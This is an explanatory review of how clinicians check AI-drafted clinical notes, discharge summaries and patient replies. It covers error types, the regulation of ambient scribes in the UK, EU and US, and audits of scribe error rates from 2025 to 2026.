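# Clinician review as a safeguard for AI-written clinical text

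## The texts clinicians review and the errors they can contain

Large language models (LLMs) are trained on text and write by predicting what comes next. In medicine, they now draft consultation notes, summaries of hospital stays, replies to patients and answers to clinical questions. The drafts read fluently, but some contain false statements or omit facts that matter for the patient's care. The usual safeguard is clinician review, in which a doctor, nurse or other clinician reads, corrects and approves the draft before anyone files or sends it. The protection this gives depends on the errors in the drafts and how many of them the reviewer notices.

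An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for organisations in the English health service that adopt such software, lists what it can do: record speech, transcribe it, summarise the transcript (often under a template), attach clinical codes, write letters and fill in parts of the patient's record. Most of these steps use the output of an earlier one, so an early mistake can end up in the patient's record.

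### One consultation, from microphone to record

In an invented case, a 61-year-old man sees his general practitioner about a dry cough that began six weeks ago, and his wife comes with him. He takes ramipril, a blood-pressure drug that can cause coughing. The doctor replaces it with losartan, 50 mg once a day, and plans a blood test in two weeks. The man has not lost weight. He mentions in passing that penicillin once gave him a rash, and his wife says that she has asthma.

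An error can enter before the software has done anything. If the couple had spoken through an interpreter, the interpreter's mistake could have ended up in the note, as happened with both scribes in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a study of simulated consultations. A microphone also picks up only sound, and *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of scribes, points out that body language and visible distress never reach the software. If the man taps his breastbone and says "it catches here", the transcript will include the word "here" but not the place he tapped.

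Transcription can introduce misheard words. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a Dutch cardiology clinic reports that its software transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, which means plant care. A clinician is unlikely to file that by accident, but a plausible substitute is more dangerous. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same consultations through three commercial scribes. One of the resulting notes replaced the skin cream Cetraben with cetirizine, an oral antihistamine. The software can also confuse speakers. Clinicians quoted in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts with this error, including one that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient.

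Next the LLM turns the transcript into a note. *For the record*, a review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that a transcript is meant to match what people said, whereas writing a record takes judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out. The model may omit the penicillin rash as small talk. It may also fill a gap with whatever a note of this kind usually contains. Fox and colleagues found notes of telephone consultations that included findings from a physical examination, which nobody could have carried out. The scribes they tested had no access to a patient record, and where a patient's name was inaudible, one product inserted "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. A scribe connected to the record has less need to guess at names, but it then depends on a second input that may be wrong or out of date.

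Some developers add an automated check at this point. An LLM judge is a model that reads a source and a draft and reports errors without rewriting the draft. In a self-correction loop, the model that wrote the draft or another model checks it, and a model then rewrites it. These two steps repeat until the check finds no errors or the loop reaches a set limit. The verifier is the model in the loop that judges whether each claim is supported.

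Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built such a loop for questions about heart disease. One model writes an answer. The system splits the answer into single claims and retrieves guideline passages relevant to each. The verifier compares each claim with its passages, and only the claims it rejects go back for rewriting. The loop converges when the verifier accepts every claim, but some of the accepted claims may be false. The verifier may also reject a true claim, and the rewrite can then introduce an error.

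The draft now goes to the doctor. NHS England tells organisations to make sure that users "review and approve" outputs before any further action. The doctor can overlook an error or introduce a new one while editing. After approval, a clinician who copies the note by hand between unconnected systems may paste it into the wrong patient's file. Once filed, the note becomes part of the source for later drafts. If it wrongly includes "no known allergies", the next referral letter can repeat the error and still match the record.

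### Discharge summaries, replies to patients and clinical answers

A draft's source is the conversation, patient record or guideline that someone checks it against. For an ambient scribe's note, this is mainly a single conversation. A discharge summary condenses a hospital stay for the patient and for the clinicians who take over, and its source is longer and messier. The source includes notes, test results and plans that several people wrote at different times, and later entries have made some of these out of date. A model can repeat an outdated entry as if it were current, even when summarizing a shorter visit. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* describes a case in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, presented the plan from a shift handover as the final plan, although the final decision was that the patient was safe to go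 home.

Some discharge texts are meant for patients. In the study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating physician looks for false statements, missing warnings, and simplifications that make an instruction vague or unsafe.

Many clinics let patients write to them through a portal, which is a secure website or app connected to the medical record. An LLM can draft the reply from the patient's message and parts of the chart, and a clinician edits and sends it. The patient may act on the reply before any other professional sees it, so *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* names urgency and warning symptoms as the things to verify in such messages.

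LLMs also answer clinicians' questions, such as which treatment a published guideline recommends. Masimov and colleagues note that European cardiology guidelines change every few years, so what a model learned in training may come from an outdated version. They classify these version mismatches separately from true hallucinations.

### Hallucinations, wrong details, omissions and misplaced text

A hallucination is a statement in the draft that the source contradicts or does not support. An omission is clinically relevant information in the source that the draft leaves out. The table shows how these and two related errors could appear in the note about the man with the cough.

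| Error | In the consultation | In the draft note |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: unsupported addition | Nobody mentions smoking | "Ex-smoker" |
| Wrong detail: dose | Losartan 50 mg once a day | "Losartan 100 mg once a day" |
| Wrong detail: negation | He has not lost weight | "Reports weight loss" |
| Wrong detail: timing | Cough for six weeks | "Cough for six days" |
| Omission | Penicillin once gave him a rash | Nothing about penicillin |
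| Misplaced text | Blood test planned in two weeks | The planned test appears under "Results" |

Researchers define these categories differently. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, sort errors into omissions, additions, wrong outputs, and irrelevant or misplaced text. Most of their additions and wrong outputs would count as hallucinations under the definition above, since a wrong dose contradicts the source just as an invented diagnosis does. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, use "hallucination" more broadly, for any misleading medical content a model generates. Two research teams can therefore report different numbers of hallucinations in the same draft even if they agree on what is wrong with it.

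Wrong details deserve their own category because the topic is right and only a word or number is wrong. Besides errors in dose, negation and timing, Fox and colleagues looked for confusion of left and right, facts attached to the wrong person, and plans recorded as completed. In one consultation, an electrocardiogram still had to be arranged, but the note recorded it as done that day. In another, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately changed the suggestion to a wrist brace, but the note, using only words from the conversation, recorded that the thumb splint had been applied.

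Text under the wrong heading can change the meaning of a medical note, even though the error looks harmless compared with an invented drug. If a temperature the patient took at home is filed under "Examination", a reader would take it for the clinician's own measurement.

Omissions are harder to identify because a good note leaves out most of the conversation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion study on automated checking, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a concise note can rightly leave out facts from the transcript. Whether a missing fact counts as an omission therefore depends on its relevance, and two clinicians may disagree about that. Notes can also record the same fact in more than one place. If the penicillin rash is missing from the allergy list but present in the history, one auditor may count an omission and another may not.

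### Contradicted, unsupported, or faithful and wrong

Both "losartan 100 mg" and "ex-smoker" are hallucinations, but a reviewer has to check them differently. The first contradicts the source, and the reviewer can confirm the error from one passage of the transcript. No passage contradicts "ex-smoker", so the reviewer has to read the whole conversation to establish that the source does not support it. Even then, the statement may be true, because the man may have given up smoking years ago.

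The distinction predates today's AI scribes. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the source document and extrinsic if it ignores that material. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defined the extrinsic kind as output the source can neither support nor refute, and noted that it is sometimes correct and even useful. The labels have since changed meaning. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) ties "extrinsic" to the model's training data instead of the source document, so "contradicted" and "unsupported" are safer terms.

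Both concern faithfulness, the agreement between a draft and its source, which is different from medical correctness. Suppose the doctor means 50 mg of losartan but says "five hundred". A note with 500 mg is faithful but gives a dangerous dose, while a note with 50 mg is medically correct but contradicts the source. Even a verifier that works as designed will accept the first note and flag the second if it has only the transcript. *The Map of Misbelief* includes a non-medical example in which the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful.

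The same is true of mistakes of judgement. If the cough comes from a lung tumour and the doctor blames ramipril, a faithful note will record ramipril as the suspected cause. It should, because the record has to show what the doctor thought and did. NHS England wants suppliers to set limits that reduce the risk of users getting a scribe to suggest diagnoses, especially when the product is not registered as a medical device. A scribe within those limits should not correct the doctor's reasoning. Clinician review can in principle catch both sorts of error, because the doctor knows what she meant and can reconsider whether it was right, whereas a check against the transcript can only test whether the note is faithful.

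### What the reviewer has to compare the draft with

A doctor who reviews the note minutes after the visit can check it against her memory, the patient's earlier record and perhaps a transcript. Her memory is more useful for catching additions and wrong outputs than omissions. Biro and colleagues point out that additions and wrong outputs are on the page, so the reader only needs to recognise that something is off. For example, she may notice an incorrect "reports weight loss" when she reads it. To notice an omission, such as a missing mention of penicillin, she has to recall the fact without a prompt from the draft, which becomes harder if she reviews her notes after seeing several more patients.

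Clinicians can check the text against a transcript instead of relying on memory if the product shows the transcript and keeps it long enough. NHS England suggests that buyers ask about both, and about whether users can correct the transcript. Checking takes time, and *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found repeated and missing words that could make transcripts harder to consult quickly. If the error arose in the transcription itself, the reviewer needs the audio or her own recollection to catch it.

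A reviewer is in a weaker position when she checks the summary of a long chart. She may never have met the patient, and other people wrote most of the source documents, so she can't rely on memory. Without reading the chart she can judge only whether the summary is plausible, but if she reads all of it, the summary has saved her little time. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that eases this problem for patients with heart failure. It searches for a fixed list of items that matter in the disease and links key details in the summary to their source documents. The reviewer can use a link to check a statement in seconds, but the links can't lead her to facts missing from the summary. The fixed list gives some protection against omissions, but only for the items on it.

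Researchers measure how well reviewers do by the catch rate, which is the share of errors in a draft that a reviewer finds and adequately corrects. A reviewer who notices a wrong dose but replaces it with another wrong dose has not caught the error. Calculating the catch rate requires a full list of the errors in the draft. Nobody has such a list in an ordinary clinic, where a log of edits shows what clinicians changed but not what they missed. Experimenters get around this by using planted errors, which they put into drafts on purpose. A residual error of a check, whether by a model or a person, is any error still in the text after that check.

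One common explanation for missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, list it among the safety risks from their review of 78 studies, and *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that reviewers short of time may accept fluent text that is wrong. But a missed error doesn't prove automation bias. The reviewer may have had no transcript, or may have forgotten the remark about penicillin, and would then have missed the same gap in a note typed by a colleague.

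## Why rules and institutions rely on clinician review

Regulators know that reviewers miss errors. NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes tells users to approve every output, but it also lists automation bias among the risks. Health services and lawmakers still rely on review, partly because of what the clinician knows.

### The case for review

A clinician can add context that an AI scribe misses and judge what should stay out of the record. If a patient with a cough taps his breastbone, the doctor sees it but the scribe does not. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente, told HealthDay (2026) that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say, and that his scribe struggles to pick that up. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises removing facts about other people that the record doesn't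 need, so a doctor would have to decide whether a wife's asthma belongs in her husband's note. This argument for review is weaker for a discharge summary if the reviewer never met the patient.

The clinician is also accountable for the result and can lose her licence, whereas nobody can discipline a model. NHS England makes the user "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what goes into the record, and suggests ending letters with a line stating that a professional has reviewed the content and takes responsibility for it. Review also has a role in data protection, because UK law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. NHS England says that checking the output "ensures" that the information is accurate and fair, but that is true only if the check works.

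A review rule is also practical because a health service can impose it on every product at once, without first certifying each model, and the rule still applies after a supplier replaces the model in an update. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 different scribes are in use across the health service in England. NHS England keeps a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

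Review is also an alternative to banning LLMs. Moëll and Sand Aronsson, in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, argue that a ban would probably drive clinicians to use LLMs without their institution's knowledge, and they propose mandatory verification instead. But a clinician's signature doesn't guarantee that the text is correct. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model drafts a discharge summary that lists a discontinued drug as continued, and a rushed resident skims it, misses the error and signs. The patient's own doctor keeps prescribing the drug, and the patient is readmitted to hospital.

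### Review and the definition of a medical device

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on whether a professional has the chance to review its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the resulting division into "device" software, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, and "non-device" software, which is exempt. One condition for exemption is that the developer intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them. The FDA gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, final guidance issued in January 2026.

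Of the texts in the previous section, answers to clinicians' questions fit this rule best because they make recommendations, unlike notes that only record a conversation. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers make review possible by stating the software's intended use, patient population and required inputs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. Both factors affect whether a clinician has a realistic chance to check the recommendation. But the statutory condition concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, and does not require anyone to count how often clinicians detect a wrong recommendation.

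British law also starts from the manufacturer's intention. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, published its guidance on scribes, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, on 29 July 2026. The guidance works through nine examples. A scribe that only transcribes or summarises a conversation is not a medical device, and neither is software that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record. In these examples, a clinician reviews and edits the text. A scribe that files transcripts without review and then orders tests on its own is a device.

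Even with clinician review, a product that suggests diagnoses is a medical device, and so is a plain summariser if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis". None of the nine examples covers an AI scribe that only writes notes and files them without review.

Manufacturers of scribes classified as medical devices must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Makers of other scribes do not have these duties under device law, although a separate clinical safety standard requires suppliers in England to verify that their products are safe. In its guidance, the MHRA does not ask anyone to measure how well clinician review works, but it does rank the ways to reduce risk. Manufacturers should first design a hazard out or add other protections, and only then consider warnings. An on-screen reminder to check the note is a warning, so it ranks among the weakest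 measures.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that they must catch or prescribe a test for them.

Many scribes may never come under Article 14. The Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is high-risk only if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and also needs assessment by an outside body. Some assessments have concluded that a scribe that only drafts an entry for a doctor to confirm might not be a device, though the article describes a push towards treating scribes as devices. If those assessments are right, a scribe can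 fall outside Article 14 because a doctor reviews its drafts, and its developer then has no duty under that article to address automation bias in its design.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

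### What counts as having reviewed a draft

NHS England's rules apply to scribes whether or not they are medical devices. Users must check every note "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review" and correct any errors before the text enters the record. If the scribe has translated the consultation, someone who knows the language may need to check it too. In July 2026, NHS England and the MHRA wrote to hospital trusts about the new device guidance. The letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), asks boards to assure themselves that users remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" the output before anyone relies on it for care. MHRA (2026) said the same day that neither this responsibility nor the law had changed.

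Of the rules in this section, NHS England's come closest to requiring a measurement. The third and current version of its guidance calls for ongoing audits of clinical documentation and for organisations to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Its separate information governance guidance mentions audits "where needed" to make sure users check thoroughly. NHS England stopped updating that guidance in March 2026 because it is retiring the website. Neither document sets a minimum catch rate.

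An audit could measure the catch rate only if the organisation kept the recordings and unedited drafts to compare with the filed notes. But NHS England's guidance allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they still need these to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. It also suggests telling patients that the recording will be deleted after the check. An organisation that doesn't plan its audit in advance may therefore have nothing to compare the notes with.

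Under California's AB 3030, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a human (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Neither is required if the message was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider" (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence in health care services*, 2024). The law has been in force since 1 January 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services Bill (AB 3030)*).

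AB 3030 does not require a minimum reading time, a comparison with the chart or any measurement of what reviewers miss. A clinic can omit the disclaimer from a portal reply once a nurse has read and reviewed it, whether the nurse compared it with the record or only glanced at it. Without it, the patient has less reason to question an odd sentence, although Stanciuc reports that Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, found that patients are often the ones who notice a scribe's errors. Physicians who break the law come under the jurisdiction of the state's medical boards, as the Medical Board of California (2024) noted before the law was enacted. Leaving out a required disclaimer violates AB 3030, but overlooking an error in a reviewed message does not.

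As amended in March 2026, a later Californian bill, *AB 2575* (California Assembly Committee on Health, 2026), would require clinics to tell staff that they may override an AI tool's output when their professional judgement calls for it. Nurses need that permission to act on errors they notice, but it doesn't make them more likely to notice errors.

### The American dispute over user testing and AI transparency

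Well-designed software and information about its weaknesses can also help reviewers. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) oversees both through its certification rules for electronic health records. In December 2025, it proposed a deregulation known as HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of 60 certification criteria and revised seven. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* included a plan to "fully remove" the requirements for AI model cards, which give users information about how developers built and tested a tool. HealthDay reported that the proposal also dropped the requirement for user-centred design testing, in which developers test their products with doctors and nurses.

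Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the American hospital system MedStar Health, told HealthDay that no federal safeguard existed to vet scribe software and that he feared the rules would be loosened further. He gave the example of a medication list so cluttered that a doctor picks the wrong drug. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the AI criterion. The American College of Physicians warned that a lack of clarity could undermine clinicians' trust and increase liability costs.

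Supporters answered that the old rules were too burdensome and did too little to help. Ryan Howells of Leavitt Partners, a consultancy for digital health companies, said that they put "way too much burden" on record systems. Officials added that few clinicians had used the model cards. People even disagreed about how the proposal would affect user testing. Leigh Burchell of Altera Digital Health, which develops electronic records, read it as still requiring testing but no longer requiring the results to be reported.

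ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, with effect from 28 December. It removed 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34. It still removed the AI requirements, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Developers of certified records no longer have to supply the "source attributes", the facts that made up the model cards, or meet the risk-management requirements for predictive tools. They also no longer submit plans for testing their products in real use, and they report results only for certain data connections, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

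This is in tension with the FDA's position. The FDA recommends that developers describe how they built and validated decision-support software to keep it outside device regulation, while ONC, part of the same government department, has stopped requiring similar disclosures in certified records. Still, the loss may matter less to a clinician reviewing a note than it seems. A hospital might learn from a model card that a tool tends to confuse speakers, but the doctor would still have to notice that today's note wrongly records the wife's asthma as the patient's. User testing is more relevant because it can show whether doctors notice a wrong value on the screen. Neither requirement obliged developers to measure how often clinicians catch errors in AI-written text.

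### Vigilance, blame and the comparison with trainees

The main objection to relying on review is that people are poor at watching for rare errors over long periods. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter made this objection in *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark*, a 2024 Viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA. Suppose that one note in 50 contains a dangerous error and a doctor signs 25 notes a day. She will meet such an error about once every two days, and nearly all her other checks will find nothing dangerous. If the software improves, the errors become rarer and she has even less reason to expect one. The experiments described later examine how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

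Workload makes the problem worse. Institutions buy AI scribes partly to save time. Boyer told HealthDay he worried that managers would count on those savings and schedule more patients, leaving him with more notes to correct and less time for each. Kaiser Permanente responded that it does not require clinicians to use AI.

Critics also object that a duty to review shifts the blame. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors in the UK, opposed the MHRA's decision to leave some scribes outside device regulation. It argues in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that when such a scribe contributes to harm, responsibility "will fall more heavily on individual clinicians and trusts". BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates similarly complain that the decision relies on doctors to judge products they have no training to assess.

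techUK, the suppliers' trade body, disagrees. Its *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) describes most scribes as administrative tools that make no clinical decisions, and points out that trusts can still demand device classification when they buy them. The Royal College argues that summarising involves choosing what matters, and that those choices can influence later decisions. The penicillin rash example supports the college. A scribe that leaves out the rash makes no recommendation, but the next prescriber may rely on the incomplete record.

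It is less clear who would pay for such an error. NHS England calls liability for AI "largely uncharted", with little case law. It warns that a trust or general practice may be liable because it can't delegate its duty of care to a supplier, though it could still take legal action against the supplier. In England, a patient may therefore have a claim against the institution, while the clinician remains professionally responsible for the note. British policy may yet shift some of this liability. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the MHRA has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, and its priorities include stronger checks on products after sale. Accepting the recommendations does not itself change the law.

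Defenders of review argue that doctors have long signed for other people's work. A consultant approves a trainee's discharge summary, and a surgeon signs a letter that a transcriptionist typed from dictation. Defenders say these signatures are useful even though doctors occasionally miss errors, and that signing makes clear who must correct a mistake.

The comparison works well for responsibility and less well for detecting errors. The surgeon is checking words she composed, whereas an ambient scribe selects what goes into the note. A trainee may tell the consultant which dose he was unsure about, and he can explain later where a statement came from. He answers for his own work, and the consultant learns over months which of his summaries need a closer look. A scribe's supplier can change the model overnight, and what the doctor has learned about its output may no longer apply.

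## Audits of AI-written notes: how many errors reach the reviewer

Two research teams and a Canadian province have tested AI-written notes that no clinician had yet corrected. Their main results range from false statements in 1.47% of sentences to inaccuracies in all 20 products tested. Much of that gap comes from differences in what they counted as errors and how strictly they judged them.

### False and missing sentences

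For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check AI-written notes sentence by sentence. The team ran 18 experiments, each with a different prompt or workflow. In each one, an LLM wrote notes from the transcripts of 25 mock British general practice consultations between real clinicians and actors playing patients. The experiments produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences.

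Two doctors compared each note with its transcript and marked hallucinated sentences in the note and sentences in the transcript that the note had omitted. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 note sentences (1.47%), and 84 of these (44%) were major. Fabricated statements accounted for 43% of the hallucinations, and negation errors, such as recording a symptom as absent when the patient had it, accounted for 30%. The notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major.

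The omission rate looks low partly because the total includes greetings, repetition and small talk, which a good note leaves out. Omissions are the larger problem when counted per note, with an average of about three major omissions and one major hallucination in every five notes, although a fact that took several sentences to discuss may count more than once. A reviewer who reads only the draft is also less likely to notice an omission than a hallucination, as the first section explained.

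The 1.47% is an average over 18 designs, including some that the team rejected. In one design, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. That design produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments. With a better prompt, the model made one major hallucination in 25 notes, though it still made 10 major omissions. An earlier version of that prompt had led to four major hallucinations, but the drop to one could be chance.

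All seven authors (Asgari and colleagues) were affiliated with Tortus AI, a London company. Its *CREOLA* page promotes the paper and advertises the company's ambient scribe to general practitioners. The company therefore had a commercial interest in a low error rate.

The doctors compared each note with the transcript the model had received, so their count leaves out any transcription errors. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) measured those errors by comparing Google's NotebookLM transcripts of 12 recorded simulated visits with ones a physician had typed. NotebookLM dropped or replaced 3.3% of the words, and an average of 19 errors per visit changed the meaning. It got 7.2% of the patients' words wrong, compared with 1.9% of the words spoken by the medical students who played the doctor.

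Many of those 19 errors would never reach the record, because NotebookLM is a general-purpose tool and a note uses only part of what people say.

### From sentences to whole notes

Clinicians sign whole notes, so the chance that a note contains any error matters more to them than the rate per sentence. Suppose that each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others. The chance that a note of 25 sentences contains at least one is then

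1 − (1 − 0.0147)^25 ≈ 0.31,

or about 31%. For a note of 29 sentences, the average length in the Tortus study, it is about 35%, and for one of 50 sentences about 52%. In practice, errors tend to occur together, for example when a recording is poor. If they do, fewer notes contain an error, but each of those notes contains more of them.

In a preprint from August 2026, Fox and colleagues put 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and obtained 565 notes. Of these, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one error that remained after the researchers' checks.

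The 31.3% and the worked example's 31% measure different things, so their similarity does not validate either figure. The example covers only hallucinations and depends on the choice of 25 sentences. The 31.3% also includes omissions and misplaced text, but excludes errors that the checkers judged too minor or defensible. Both studies used a collection of consultations called PriMock57, for which Fox and colleagues found errors in 43.4% of notes.

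Their procedure used AI models at every stage. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times, listed 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then read the note and transcript and tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 findings. Different searches could find the same error, so the team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Most notes had no findings, while one had 18.

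The three scribes had rates of 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the scribes on these figures. The scribe with the lowest rate received written transcripts, while the other two worked from audio. It also wrote two notes per consultation, so it supplied half of all the notes and lowered the overall rate.

Excluding invented identities and dates, which access to a patient record might have prevented, lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. The share could differ for scribes connected to a record, because the record might not prevent every error of those two kinds and might cause new ones.

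The overall error rate also depends on the mix of consultations, so it is not an estimate of the rate in any particular clinic. All the consultations were simulated or scripted, and the team wrote 40 of them, including 30 with traps for the software. The traps did not inflate the overall rate, because the notes on those scripts had a lower error rate (18.3%) than the notes on the mock British consultations.

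The authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. They did not test or use any Composo products. They have published their prompts and findings, but not the full notes or the names of the scribes they tested, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't recheck the figures for each scribe.

### What the scribes got wrong

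The largest group of errors involved allergies and medicines. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded 500 mg, half the intended dose. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies. The note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which could lead a later clinician to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

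Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not. The note still included an examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues found this error in ten consultations, but could not calculate a rate because they did not know how many of the other consultations were remote.

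Other notes left out the diagnosis. In one consultation, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the suspected illness. All 53 findings of this kind came from one scribe and appeared with both of its note templates, which suggests a fault in the product's format. In another consultation, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed.

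Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A doctor who remembers that the visit was by telephone has good reason to question an examination section, but less reason to question a precise date. When one patient said that the pain "started yesterday", the scribe wrote August 9, 2026, apparently calculated from the day of the test. Fox and colleagues suspect that clinicians would overlook such details, but they did not test this.

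They graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning the error would plausibly change clinical action or safety. This proportion is high partly because the models had already discarded the errors they considered unimportant. Even so, the grades complicate the argument that reviewers fail because dangerous errors are rare. If these rates held in a clinic, a doctor signing 25 notes a day would receive about eight with errors, many of them serious.

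### The tests of 20 approved scribes in Ontario

Government-approved scribes made similar mistakes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested products before adding them to a list from which health providers can buy. It sent all bidders the same two recordings of simulated consultations. They ran their software and returned the notes, which medical professionals assessed.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the results for the 20 scribes that won approval:

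| Problem in the notes | Scribes affected |
|---|---|
| Invented information, such as a referral or blood test nobody had mentioned | 9 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missing details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |

Every approved scribe had at least one of these problems. One invented statement was "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. A made-up negative finding like this could persuade a later doctor that an examination had already ruled something out.

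These figures count products, so they can't be compared with the share of notes reported in the other audits. The 12 scribes that recorded the wrong drug could have done so in 12 to 24 of the 40 notes. The 20 results also aren't independent, because a drug name that was hard to hear in one recording could have caused errors in many scribes' notes.

Accuracy made up only 4% of the score used to approve AI scribes, while a company's presence in Ontario made up 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a product could have scored zero on it and still qualified. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

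Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for government procurement, replied that the errors came from tests and were "not actually in operational use with doctors", Futurism reports. He is right that the tests do not show how often errors occur in Ontario's clinics. Two recordings are a small sample, and the companies may have improved their products since the approved list took effect in April 2025.

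But the tests could also have made the software look more accurate than it is. The companies produced the notes unobserved. They signed a statement that they had not edited them, but the Auditor General of Ontario, Shelley Spence, warned that a company could still have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. She said that about 5,000 doctors in the province used the scribes.

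The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies "a manageable risk" if there is careful procurement and human review. At the time of the audit, Ontario had guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but the scribes did not have to make doctors confirm they had done so. The auditor recommended adding this step, and Supply Ontario agreed to examine whether it was feasible.

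### How the standard of judgement changes the count

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the error count depends on how strict the judge is. They had the same model, Claude Opus 5, judge 1,295 possible errors from 115 of their notes under two instructions.

The model judged the same possible errors, using the same notes and transcripts, under two instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient one was to uphold it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model upheld 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

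The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A doctor with 25 notes to sign would have about 24 to correct instead of about seven. The gap is so large because judgments differ on problems such as text under the wrong heading. The full panel of models upheld 4.3% of these cases under the strict instruction, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Most reviewers would move a misplaced sentence, even though it is easy to defend as harmless.

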